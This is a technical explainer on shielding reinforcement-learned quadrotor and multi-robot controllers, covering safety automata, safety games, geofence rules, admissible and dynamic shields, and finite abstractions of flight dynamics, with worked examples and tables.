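# Shielding learned policies of quadrotors and multi-robot teams

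## How a shield keeps a learned policy safe

Shielding makes a learned controller obey a safety rule, both during training and after deployment. A shield sits between the controller and the robot and lets through only those actions after which the robot can still obey the rule. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems in general, which are programs that answer a stream of inputs with a stream of outputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Errors that do no damage in a simulator can crash a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, into a wall.

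A learned policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to actions. Designers can define a quadrotor's actions in several quite different ways, and their choice largely determines whether a shield is feasible.

### What the policy commands, and where a shield fits

A quadrotor normally flies under a stack of controllers. The top layer picks waypoints, the next turns them into velocities, the one below turns velocities into a total thrust and body rates (how fast the vehicle should rotate about each of its axes), and the bottom layer sets the motors. A learned policy can issue commands at any of these levels. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compares policies that output velocities, thrust with body rates, or the thrust of each rotor. *OmniDrones* (2023), a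 simulation platform, adds a variant that outputs the vehicle's attitude and total thrust. Recent policies still differ in the level they command. The policy in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) commands thrust and body rates, while the one in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) commands motor speeds directly.

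The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues need a finite list of states and actions, which is impractical at the motor level. The simulator of Kaufmann and colleagues describes the vehicle with 17 numbers (position, orientation, velocity, body rates and four rotor speeds), and dividing each into ten intervals gives 10¹⁷ states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a recent overview in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that current methods can handle up to billions of states. Position and velocity alone are six numbers, which give a million states when divided the same way. An automaton shield should therefore work at the level of waypoints or velocities and leave lower-level control to conventional controllers.

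Two groups have flown related safety filters on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor, and both filtered commands before they reached the low-level controller. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, So, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) filtered moves on a grid and sent the centre of each chosen cell to that controller as a waypoint. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) checked the commands of the position control loop and left the onboard orientation loop alone. The first filter computes a function that scores how well the drone can still meet its rule, and the second computes the set of states the drone might reach over the next few steps. Neither solves a game on an automaton. The flights are evidence that a filter can intervene at this level on real hardware, though only with one small drone in a laboratory.

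Higher-level commands make tracking less accurate, especially in fast flight. In real flights by Kaufmann and colleagues, policies that output velocities strayed from a racing trajectory by about 2 metres on average, compared with 53 centimetres for policies that output thrust and body rates. In hover, the errors were only 6 and 4 centimetres. A shield over velocity commands therefore suits a delivery or inspection drone much better than a racing one.

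### Model, rule and game

Reinforcement learning usually models the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S with an initial state, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. In state s, the policy picks an action a, the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the learner receives a reward. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

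A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several robots. Each robot i has its own action set Aᵢ and may have its own reward. The next state depends on the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ), which combines the actions of all the robots in that step. Five robots with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, and this growth in combinations is the main reason joint games are hard to use for whole teams.

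Neither definition contains a safety rule, so the designer writes one separately, typically in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of events. LTL combines propositions that are true or false at each step with operators for time. X p means p holds at the next step, G p means p holds at every step from now on, F p means p holds eventually, and p U q means p holds until q does. For example, the rule "never cross the fence" is written G ¬crossed.

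Shields handle safety rules, which are rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. A rule that the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes is a safety rule, because a violation is certain once 30 minutes have passed without the drone arriving. A rule that the drone must eventually reach its target is not a safety rule, because no matter how long the drone has taken, it might still arrive.

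Every safety rule in LTL has an equivalent safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state when the robot breaks the rule. No transition leads from the error state back to a safe one, so a single violation makes the whole run unsafe (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*). The fence rule needs only one safe state and the error state, but rules about duration need more states to count the steps. For example, in one grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton must record how long the robot has been there.

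The automaton can detect a violation but can't predict one, because it contains no information about how the robot moves. The designer therefore supplies a finite model, or abstraction, that represents the robot's continuous motion as a set of states and transitions. The model specifies which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It is sound if it includes everything the robot can do. It may also include things the robot never does, which reduces performance but not safety.

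Pairing each state of the model with each state of the automaton gives the safety game. Its two players are the controller, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks any outcome the model allows. The controller loses if play ever reaches an error state. Treating the wind, as part of the environment, as an opponent makes the result hold for every wind the model allows.

The winning region W is the set of game states from which the controller can stay safe for ever. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard way to find it, which works backwards from disaster:

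1. Put all the error states into a set of lost states.
2. Add every state from which, whatever action the controller takes, the environment has some reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing. The states left over are W.

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. In that article's example, a drone crosses a gridded city in a southwest wind that can push it diagonally. From one cell beside a building, the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east, so the cell is unsafe even though it is empty.

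### A drone in front of a fence

A smaller case is simple enough to solve by hand. A drone moves along a line of cells towards a fence at speed 0, 1 or 2. In each step, the controller keeps the speed or changes it by 1, and the drone then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The number of free cells between the drone and the fence is d, and the speed of the last move is v. The rule is that d must never fall below zero. The environment has no choices, so only the controller's moves matter.

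We start with the states in which the drone has already crossed the fence, then find the states on the near side that lead there whatever the controller does. These states are lost. The state d = 0, v = 2 is lost because the next speed can only be 1 or 2, and both carry the drone over the fence. The state d = 0, v = 1 is not lost, because the controller can still choose speed 0 and stop. Nor is d = 1, v = 2, because the controller can choose speed 1, reach the last free cell and stop one step later.

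The next pass checks for states from which every choice ends beyond the fence or in the state (d = 0, v = 2). There are none, because each remaining state has at least one way to slow down in time, so the computation stops. The winning region W is every state on the near side of the fence except (d = 0, v = 2). The shield allows a speed if the resulting state lies in W.

| Free cells d | Allowed after speed 0 | Allowed after speed 1 | Allowed after speed 2 |
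|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none (lost) |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

In the row for d = 2, a drone that chooses speed 2 lands on the last free cell, which is still inside the fence, so it has broken no rule. A checker that checks only one step ahead would allow this move, but would then have no action it could allow on the next step. The shield blocks the move because it leads to (d = 0, v = 2).

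The same reasoning applies at higher top speeds. A drone at speed v that slows by 1 each step covers v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops, so it needs three free cells at speed 3 and six at speed 4. A real quadrotor's braking distance is harder to establish, but the shield uses it in the same way.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres a second, consumers draw off between 0 and 1, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game, with the consumers as the opponent, has 602 states. Solving it produces a limit that nobody wrote into the rule, which is that the valve must not be opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, and the level must stay below 100.

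### Before the policy or after it

A pre-posed shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it "preemptive") acts before the policy chooses an action. In game state g, with current observation l, it gives the policy the set of all actions a whose successor δ(g, l, a) lies in W, where δ is the game's transition function. The policy then picks from that set. A post-posed shield acts after the policy chooses. It passes the chosen action on if the successor lies in W, and otherwise substitutes an action whose successor does. With the drone at d = 2 and speed 2, a pre-posed shield allows only speed 1, while a post-posed shield replaces a choice of speed 2 with speed 1. Each time a shield of either kind removes or replaces an action the policy would have taken, that counts as one intervention.

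The practical differences are mostly in how the shield connects to the policy. A pre-posed shield needs a policy that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common learning algorithms have versions that do. A post-posed shield also works on a finished policy that was trained without a shield, but it has to choose a replacement for each unsafe action. For example, at d = 2 after speed 1, it could replace a choice of 2 with either 1 or 0. The basic construction fixes an arbitrary safe action in advance. As a refinement, Alshiekh and colleagues have the policy rank the actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert each kind of shield into the other, so that the choices a post-posed shield leaves unchanged are exactly those the matching pre-posed shield offers.

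The shield also has minimal interference, meaning that it forbids an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation of the rule. This property makes the shield useful, since a shield that grounded the drone forever would also be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove it roughly as follows. Suppose the shield forbids action a. Then, in the game, the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps after a, using only behaviour that the model allows. Now build an MDP in which everything the model allows has positive probability. This MDP fits the model and everything the robot has observed so far, and in it action a carries a positive risk of violation that no later choice can remove. A shield that must be correct for every MDP fitting the model therefore has to forbid a.

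This property only compares a shield with other shields built from the same model, so if the model is coarse, the shield can still block many actions that would have been harmless on the real vehicle. Researchers usually call the amount of safe behaviour a shield leaves available its permissiveness, and they often measure it by counting the allowed actions. For a quadrotor, permissiveness depends mostly on how the vehicle is modelled.

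### What the guarantee rests on

Safety follows by induction. The robot starts in W, which contains no error states. The shield passes only actions whose every outcome, according to the model, is again in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so the shield always has an action it can allow. The robot therefore never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, however bad the policy is. The shield must stay on after training because the policy itself may still be unsafe. The argument also assumes a sound model, correct observations and a safe starting state, and the line of cells shows how each assumption can fail.

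A shield can fail if its model of the drone is wrong. At d = 3 and speed 2, the table allows speed 2 again, which brings the drone to d = 1, where it must slow to speed 1 in the next step. If a heavy package delays the braking by one step, the drone moves two more cells and crosses the fence, even though the shield approved every command. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that provable guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system.

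In the original construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won for the controller when the robot does something the model excludes, because the shield is only guaranteed to work where the model holds. A shield built strictly this way would allow every action from then on. A drone designer would presumably want an alarm and an emergency landing instead.

Waga and colleagues built a shield that does not need a model supplied in advance. It uses an automaton learned from the robot's own experience and allows actions that the robot has not yet tried. The shield markedly reduced violations during training but did not rule them out.

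A shield depends just as much on accurate observations. If the drone is at d = 2 with speed 2 and its position estimate is off by one cell, the shield looks up the row for d = 3 and allows speed 2, and the drone enters the lost state. Designers can compute a more cautious shield that allows an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the observation. However, no shield can correct a camera system that misclassifies a wall as sky.

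A shield cannot guarantee safety if it is switched on in a state outside the winning region, such as d = 0 and speed 2. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback for these states, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action left. For some combinations of rule and model, the winning region is empty, typically because no manoeuvre can prevent a violation in the worst gust the model allows. The designer must then relax the rule or accept a probabilistic shield, which blocks only actions whose risk of a later violation exceeds a threshold.

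A common alternative to shielding is to subtract a large amount of reward for each collision and let the policy learn to avoid them. A penalty acts on the average return, so the learner has to collide to discover it, and the finished policy may still accept a small risk for a large gain. In a simulated delivery task in the same article, a learner with such a penalty eventually learned to avoid a second drone after a series of collisions, while the shielded learner had no collisions. Kaufmann and colleagues set a crash penalty of 500, and some of their policies that command single rotors still crashed on the four fastest test trajectories when the simulated aerodynamics and delays differed from those in training. But a shield computed from the same inaccurate model would have lost its guarantee too.

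## Writing geofences, airspace limits and separation rules as automata

Most airspace rules limit where a drone may fly, how long it may stay there, or how close it may come to other aircraft. Before a shield can enforce such a rule, a designer has to rewrite it as a safety automaton. Many drones already have geofences, which are virtual boundaries that software compares with the drone's position.

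### Geofences in current practice

*A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes keep-in geofences, which confine a drone to an area, and keep-out geofences, which keep it out of places such as airports or prisons. A dual geofence combines the two, keeping the drone within a set area and out of the no-fly zones inside it. NASA's Safeguard system uses a dual geofence and also surrounds each no-fly zone with two layers. It terminates the flight in the inner layer and only gives a warning in the outer one.

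To check whether a drone is inside a circular fence, the software compares the drone's distance from the centre with the radius. For a polygon, it draws a ray from the drone's position and counts the edges the ray crosses. If the count is odd, the drone is inside.

A 2015 US Senate bill would have required geofencing in every drone sold, but it stalled (Fortune, 2015). In January 2025, a spokesperson for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers" (PetaPixel, *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely*, 2025). The Chinese manufacturer DJI had still built strict geofences into its drones. They would not take off inside a no-fly zone, and a drone that flew into one took control from the operator and landed.

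In January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks for US users with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DroneDJ (2025) reported that the company would start doing the same in its remaining no-fly zones worldwide on 17 November 2025. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*, the company's reasons were that the operator bears final responsibility and that authorities can now enforce the rules with Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position.

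A geofence warning is only useful if a pilot acts on it. When a learned policy is flying, the designer can't rely on the manufacturer's software to stop the drone at a geofence, so the shield has to include the geofence.

### From a fence to an automaton

A safety automaton reads propositions rather than coordinates, so the designer first labels the cells of the finite model. The designer labels a cell "zone" if any part of it lies in the no-fly zone, because the drone might be in that part, and "area" only if the whole cell lies inside the keep-in fence. The two rules are then G ¬zone and G area. A height limit works the same way, with cells stacked in layers.

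The warning layer doesn't need an automaton, because it exists to give the pilot time to turn round, and solving the safety game already determines how much room the drone needs at each speed. A termination layer is still worth having as a separate backup, because it can act when the shield's model is wrong.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes several layers of protection for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter would enforce the geofence and the separation distance. A separate monitor would switch the network off if the aircraft left a restricted flight envelope, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The filter's limits must lie inside the monitor's, or the monitor would end the test before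 the filter could act. The filter uses barrier functions, which limit how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary, but the same ordering would apply to an automaton shield.

The basic separation rule is that two aircraft must never come closer than a minimum distance. Its automaton has only two states, but the proposition "too close" depends on both positions, so the finite model must contain both aircraft. If each can be in any of 1,000 cells, there are a million pairs of positions, so almost all the computation the rule requires comes from the size of the model.

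Other separation rules need a lot of memory. Hobbs and colleagues want the wingman to stay 50 feet away from the path that the lead aircraft has flown over the past 60 seconds, to avoid its turbulent jet wash. With one step per second, an automaton would have to store 60 past positions. Even if the lead aircraft had only two possible moves in each step, there would be 2⁶⁰ possible histories. Forbidding a fixed region behind the lead aircraft would be more practical.

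The jet wash rule is one of their soft constraints, which they use to train the network but do not strictly enforce. A quick pass through the wash may do no harm, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. A designer who wants a hard rule for this risk can limit the number of consecutive steps the aircraft spends in the wash.

### A drone mission with six rules

Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, use a time limit of this kind in a surveillance mission. A drone flies between 15 waypoints on a map with three tall buildings, a restricted operating zone and the route of a possible adversary. In each step, a human operator and an automatic planner together send the next waypoint. A post-posed shield can replace it before it reaches the autopilot. The shield enforces six rules:

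1. Fly only between directly connected waypoints.
2. Do not stay at a waypoint where communication is unreliable.
3. Leave the restricted zone within two steps.
4. Do not visit places on the adversary's route more than once in any three steps.
5. When a ground sensor reports a possible target, visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
6. When the battery is low, return to the landing site within ten steps.

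The automaton for rule 1 has 16 states, one for each of the 15 waypoints and an error state. Its transitions are the permitted links, and any other move leads to the error state. The automaton therefore also serves as the finite model of the drone. A designer can keep the drone away from the buildings by leaving out every link that crosses a building. Rule 2 only forbids the drone from staying at certain waypoints, so it adds no states.

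Rule 3 needs a counter. If z means "the drone is in the restricted zone", the rule is G ¬(z ∧ X z ∧ X X z), which forbids three consecutive steps in the zone. The automaton has four states:

| Current state | Next waypoint outside the zone | Next waypoint inside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | First step inside |
| First step inside | Outside | Second step inside |
| Second step inside | Outside | Error |
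| Error | Error | Error |

The counter resets whenever the drone leaves the zone, so the drone can go straight back in. Humphrey and colleagues intend this, because an operator who wants to watch something in the zone would expect the drone to return whenever it can. Limiting the total time in the zone would require a counter that never resets.

To enforce several rules at once, the designer runs their automata in parallel as one product automaton. Each state of the product combines one state from each automaton, and the product is in error as soon as any of them is. In the worst case, the numbers of states multiply, so the 15 safe states of rule 1 and the three of rule 3 could give 45 combinations plus an error state. But the product of rules 1 to 3 has only 19 states, because the counter matters only at waypoints inside the zone.

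Humphrey and colleagues report the following sizes and synthesis times for the 15-waypoint map, measured on a laptop processor:

| Rules | States in the product | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 1 to 3 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 to 4 | 23 | 28 |
| 1, and 5 for one sensor | 84 | 173 |
| 1 to 3, and 5 for one sensor | 100 | 307 |
| 1 and 6 | 115 | 690 |

Deadlines require a lot of computation because the countdown can run wherever the drone is, so most waypoints need a separate state for each number of steps left. Humphrey and colleagues did not time all six rules together. A larger map also requires more computation, and with 31 waypoints, rule 1 alone took 122 seconds.

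### When the shield and the planner disagree

These shields take so long to compute partly because, besides enforcing the rules, they track where the planner assumes the drone is. After the shield replaces a command, the planner continues as if the drone had executed the original one, so its next commands may not make sense from the drone's real position. The shield then has to keep deviating from the planner's commands until the two positions match again.

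The earlier k-stabilizing shields of Bloem and colleagues guarantee that the deviation ends within k steps of a wrong command. In the drone mission, no such guarantee is possible for any k. Suppose the planner sends the drone to waypoint 12, in the restricted zone, and tells it to stay. The shield must move the drone out, and sends it to waypoint 15. The planner then sends the drone to 13, as if it were still at 12. No link joins 15 to 13, so the shield sends it to 14. The operator then wants the drone back at 12, so the shield has to deviate again and return it to 15, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

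A shield that keeps its deviations short may not exist. Where one does, its design assumes that the planner makes no further mistake during the recovery. If the planner does make another mistake, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its deviations short.

Humphrey and colleagues propose admissible shields to solve both problems. After a wrong command, the shield keeps a set of the positions that would have resulted from each correct command the planner could have given instead. A later command counts as a new mistake only if it is wrong from every position in the set. In that case the shield enlarges the set and continues the recovery.

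If an admissible shield can guarantee recovery, it guarantees the shortest one possible. Otherwise, it chooses the replacement that allows the fastest recovery if the planner's later commands happen to help. For example, suppose the drone is at waypoint 14 while the planner issues commands as if it were at 13. If the operator tells the drone to wait at 13, the shield can end the deviation by moving it there.

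Tracking sets of positions makes the worst-case synthesis time exponential in the number of states, since n states can form 2ⁿ sets. Humphrey and colleagues measured synthesis times and the fewest steps in which a shield could recover with the planner's help, which was between five and seven on the 15-waypoint map. They did not fly a drone or measure how often the shields would deviate in practice.

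The commands in this study came from an operator and a planner, not from a learned policy. A learned policy that observes the drone's real position at every step would base each command on that position, so this mismatch between commands and position would not arise. The designer could then keep the same automata and solve an ordinary safety game, without tracking sets of positions. A policy that commits to several waypoints in advance would still have the problem.

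### Fences that change in flight

Authorities can close airspace at short notice, and a drone may detect obstacles that are not on its map. Recomputing the shield from scratch each time takes too long, and preparing one for every situation is usually impossible, because n fences that can each be on or off have 2ⁿ combinations.

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) solve much of this problem by computing one shield for each possible fence in advance. The parametric specification is the list of possible fences, and the rule in force at any moment consists of the active ones. During operation, the method allows only the actions that the shields for all active fences allow.

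This intersection can leave the robot with no action at all. For example, a street may have one exit to the left and one to the right, and a drone in it may not stop or turn back. One fence closes the left exit and the other closes the right. Each shield alone would let the drone enter the street, because one exit remains open, but with both fences active the drone would be trapped. The method therefore marks states with no available action as losing and solves the safety game again with the remaining actions. This gives the same result as computing one shield for both fences together, but it is faster because the separate shields have already excluded many actions.

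Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground robot with a learned controller in 70 random navigation problems with stationary obstacles. The robot never collided, although it sometimes got stuck. Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the size of the grid cells. Updating them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the slower updates would come many steps too late for a vehicle that can't stop and wait.

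When a fence changes, the robot may also be outside the new shield's winning region. To prevent a collision in this case, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's sensor range as forbidden. The old shield therefore keeps the robot within an area it has already seen, and stays in use until the robot reaches a state the new shield can handle.

This argument works only if the obstacles do not move. It doesn't cover the case where an authority closes the airspace around a drone already in flight, because the drone starts inside the forbidden zone. A rule that sets a time limit for leaving suits such closures better than an absolute ban.

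### Rules that no shield can enforce

A set of rules is unrealizable if the environment can always force a violation, which can happen when the rules conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise drivers to leave one metre when they pass a parked vehicle but forbid them to cross a solid double white line. On a narrow road with a badly parked car, a driver who wants to pass can't obey both.

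The drone mission could have a similar conflict if a sensor reported a target just as the battery ran low, and the sensor was far from the landing site. The designer would then have to give one rule priority, for instance by cancelling the sensor deadline when the battery is low.

In other cases, the rules are consistent but the vehicle is too weak to follow them. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated drone that a learned policy steers through a square with four circular danger zones. The rule allows the drone to be in a danger zone for at most one of any five consecutive steps. In each step, the drone can move itself by at most 0.5 units along each axis, but the wind can move it by up to 0.6. A steady wind can therefore push the drone into a zone and hold it there, so no shield can enforce the rule.

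A synthesis program can prove that no shield exists by producing a winning strategy for the environment, but the strategy is often too large for a person to understand. Rodríguez and colleagues look for a short explanation instead. They write out the rule for k steps and ask a solver whether some fixed sequence of gusts w causes a violation whatever actions a the drone takes:

∃w₀, …, wₖ₋₁ ∀a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁)

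Here φᵢ is the rule as it applies at step i. If no such sequence exists, each gust can instead depend on the drone's earlier moves. Every unrealizable safety rule has an explanation of this second kind for some k, but finding it takes much longer. On a set of industrial specifications, the faster of the two methods searched for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in roughly 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. For sequences that react to the system's moves, it usually got no further than 10 steps.

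The two kinds of explanation can reveal different faults. In the drone example, a fixed sequence shows that the assumed wind is too strong. If the wind were at most 0.5 units per step and the drone could measure it before acting, the drone could always hold its position. A sequence that reacts to the drone shows that the model lets the wind reverse direction from one step to the next, which the designer may consider unrealistic. The designer can tighten either assumption, but the shield then gives no guarantee in weather that violates the tightened assumption.

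Of these studies, this one comes closest to a learned drone policy with an automaton shield enforcing a no-fly rule. It shows why a shield could not be built, but gives no evidence of how well a working shield would perform.

### Common errors in writing the rules

One error is to write a rule for responding to a violation when the aim is to prevent it. In *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System Based on Reactive Synthesis*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2024) generated a controller for ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, by solving a game between the drone and its environment. The controller must raise an alarm when the drone is armed and in automatic mode, has received a command to clear its waypoints, has new waypoints, and is in the no-fly zone. The alarm makes the drone return to its launch site.

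The controller worked as intended in a simulated attack. But it responds only after the drone has entered the zone, and a drone blown in by the wind would not trigger the alarm, because nobody has cleared its waypoints. This may be adequate for detecting false commands, the purpose of the experiment, but it does not replace G ¬zone.

Position error requires a margin around the fence. If the position estimate can be wrong by 3 metres, the designer should forbid every cell within 3 metres of a keep-out zone and move a keep-in fence 3 metres inwards. If the estimate can also jump between steps, the finite model must include those jumps as moves of the environment. Braking distance needs no extra margin if the model describes the drone's braking correctly.

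Vagal and colleagues point out that when margins are too wide in cities, the buffers around neighbouring zones can interfere with each other and block legitimate routes. They draw tighter fences with alpha shapes, outlines that can follow a set of points more or less closely. Across 1,309 fences in an urban area in England, these outlines fitted the real sites more closely than automatically drawn polygons, though people had to judge the fit by eye. Computing the fences took one or two seconds longer.

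Several other errors are easiest to recognise by their symptoms:

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fence has no margin for position error | The drone enters the real zone, but the shield records no violation | Widen keep-out fences and shrink keep-in fences |
| The buffers of neighbouring fences overlap | The drone waits or circles and never reaches a permitted destination | Draw the fences more tightly or use a more accurate position sensor |
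| The rule forbids crossing the boundary in either direction | A drone that the wind has blown into the zone cannot get out | Forbid being inside the zone, and set a time limit for leaving |
| The time limit is shorter than the quickest way out | The shield blocks moves further into the zone well before the limit, and has no safe action for a drone that starts deep inside | Extend the limit or close the middle of the zone |
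| The zone is narrower than the distance the drone covers in one step | The drone's track crosses the zone, but no recorded position lies inside it | Check every cell that the drone passes through |
| The automaton counts steps that last different lengths of time | The drone obeys a two-step limit but stays longer than the law allows | Use steps of equal duration |

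## Building a finite model of a quadrotor

To turn continuous flight into a finite model, designers divide the range of each variable into intervals. One interval from each variable makes a cell, and each cell becomes one state. Every extra variable multiplies the number of cells, so designers first leave out as many variables as possible.

### From twelve variables to two

A rigid quadrotor has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and body rates. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 10¹² cells. Keeping only position and velocity reduces this to 10⁶. Solving a separate game for each of the three axes, with one position and one velocity variable per game, reduces it to 300 cells, 100 for each axis.

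Each reduction ignores something the real drone does, so the designer has to compensate with a wider margin. Stopping distance is a convenient way to measure this extra margin. A drone that flies at speed v and brakes at a m/s² stops in v²/(2a) metres, which is 3.125 m at 5 m/s with a = 4.

The model can omit orientation and body rates if the low-level controller tilts the drone much faster than the shield makes decisions. The shield can then treat acceleration as the command. In level flight, braking at 4 m/s² takes a tilt of about 22 degrees, and the drone needs time to reach it. Suppose the drone is flying at 5 m/s and speeding up at 4 m/s², and continues to speed up for 0.1 seconds after the command to brake. It reaches 5.4 m/s before it starts to slow down, and its stopping distance grows from 3.125 m to about 4.17 m.

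Splitting the axes relies on feedback linearization. The controller calculates inputs that cancel the nonlinear terms in the equations of motion, so that each axis responds only to its own command. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a quadrotor model with 14 variables, the usual 12 plus the thrust and its rate of change. The cancellation is exact only if the controller can solve for the inputs, no input hits its limit and the model matches the vehicle.

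The limits on thrust and tilt still connect the axes. If the drone can accelerate horizontally at up to 4 m/s², braking equally on both horizontal axes leaves only 2.83 m/s² for each. A shield that treats the axes separately must always assume the lower figure, which makes the stopping distance 4.42 m. It also can't handle every rule. A rectangular keep-in fence splits into one condition per axis, but the rule for avoiding a building doesn't, because the drone is clear if it is far enough away in either horizontal direction. To allow both ways of staying clear, the shield needs both horizontal axes in one game, which has 10⁴ cells at ten intervals per variable.

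With these simplifications, the drone follows the model only approximately. If its real position never differs from the model's by more than e metres, the designer can compensate by moving every fence e metres towards the drone. This bound must hold for every manoeuvre the shield allows. The tracking errors that Kaufmann and colleagues measured are averages, so a safe margin would need to be larger.

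### A game on one axis

On a single axis, the state consists of the distance d to the fence and the speed v towards it. Let the drone have three actions: brake at 4 m/s², coast, or accelerate at 4 m/s². It holds each action for a decision period of 0.5 seconds. An action is safe if the drone can still stop in time afterwards. At 5 m/s:

- If the drone brakes now, it needs 3.125 m.
- If it coasts for one period, it covers 2.5 m and then needs 3.125 m to stop, a total of 5.625 m.
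- If it accelerates, it covers 3 m, reaches 7 m/s and then needs 6.125 m to stop, a total of 9.125 m.

With 7 m to the fence, an ideal shield would therefore let the drone coast but not accelerate. To get a similar result from a finite game, the designer goes through five steps:

1. Choose the decision period and a finite set of actions.
2. Divide the states into cells, and mark a cell as an error if any part of it breaks the rule.
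3. For each cell and action, find every cell that the drone could reach by the end of the period.
4. Solve the safety game.
5. If the winning region is too small, refine the grid and repeat.

The proof of safety depends on the third step. Suppose each cell is 0.5 m long and 1 m/s wide, and a drone starts braking at a distance d between 6 and 6.5 m and a speed v between 5 and 6 m/s. After one period, its speed is between 3 and 4 m/s and its distance is between 3.5 and 4.5 m, so it may be in either of two cells. A single simulation from the centre of the starting cell ends at 4 m and misses the nearer cell.

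Several methods avoid such gaps. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) describes the direct approach, in which a reachability program computes a set containing every possible outcome from the whole cell. *Sparsity-Sensitive Finite Abstraction* (2017) starts from one representative state and adds transitions to cover the rounding error. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026), which uses a quadcopter as an example, surrounds the outcome from the cell's centre with a ball. The ball's radius is the furthest that two flights can drift apart when they start in the same cell and experience the same noise. In the braking example, a radius of 0.5 m covers both distance cells.

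The model must also cover what happens between decisions. A drone that brakes from 5 m/s comes closest to the fence after 1.25 seconds, in the middle of the third period. If it holds the same acceleration until the period ends, it moves backwards and ends up 12.5 centimetres further from the fence. A model that checked the position only at each decision would miss the closest point.

For the ground robot of Corsi and colleagues, soundness means that for every state x, action u and disturbance w, the cell containing the true next state is among the successors that the model lists for x's cell and u. Every path of the robot then has a matching path in the game. To apply the game's solution, the shield only has to look up the robot's cell and allow the actions that are safe there. Because the game also contains paths that the robot could never follow, the method may find no shield even when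 one exists.

### What grid rounding adds

In the game, the environment can place the drone anywhere in its current cell at every step. The following table shows how far from the fence a drone at exactly 5 m/s must be before the shield allows each action. The cell counts are for a 50-metre axis with speeds from −12 to 12 m/s.

| Speed cells | Distance cells | Number of cells | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
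|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | No rounding | – | 3.125 m | 5.625 m | 9.125 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 9,600 | 4 m | 6.75 m | 10.5 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 2,400 | 4.5 m | 7.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 1,600 | 6 m | 9 m | 17 m |

With cells 1 m/s wide, the shield treats a drone at 5 m/s as if it might be doing almost 6, which gives a braking distance of 6²/8 = 4.5 m. This overestimate is close to the worst case, since 5 m/s is at the bottom of its cell. At 5.9 m/s, the overestimate would be only about 15 centimetres.

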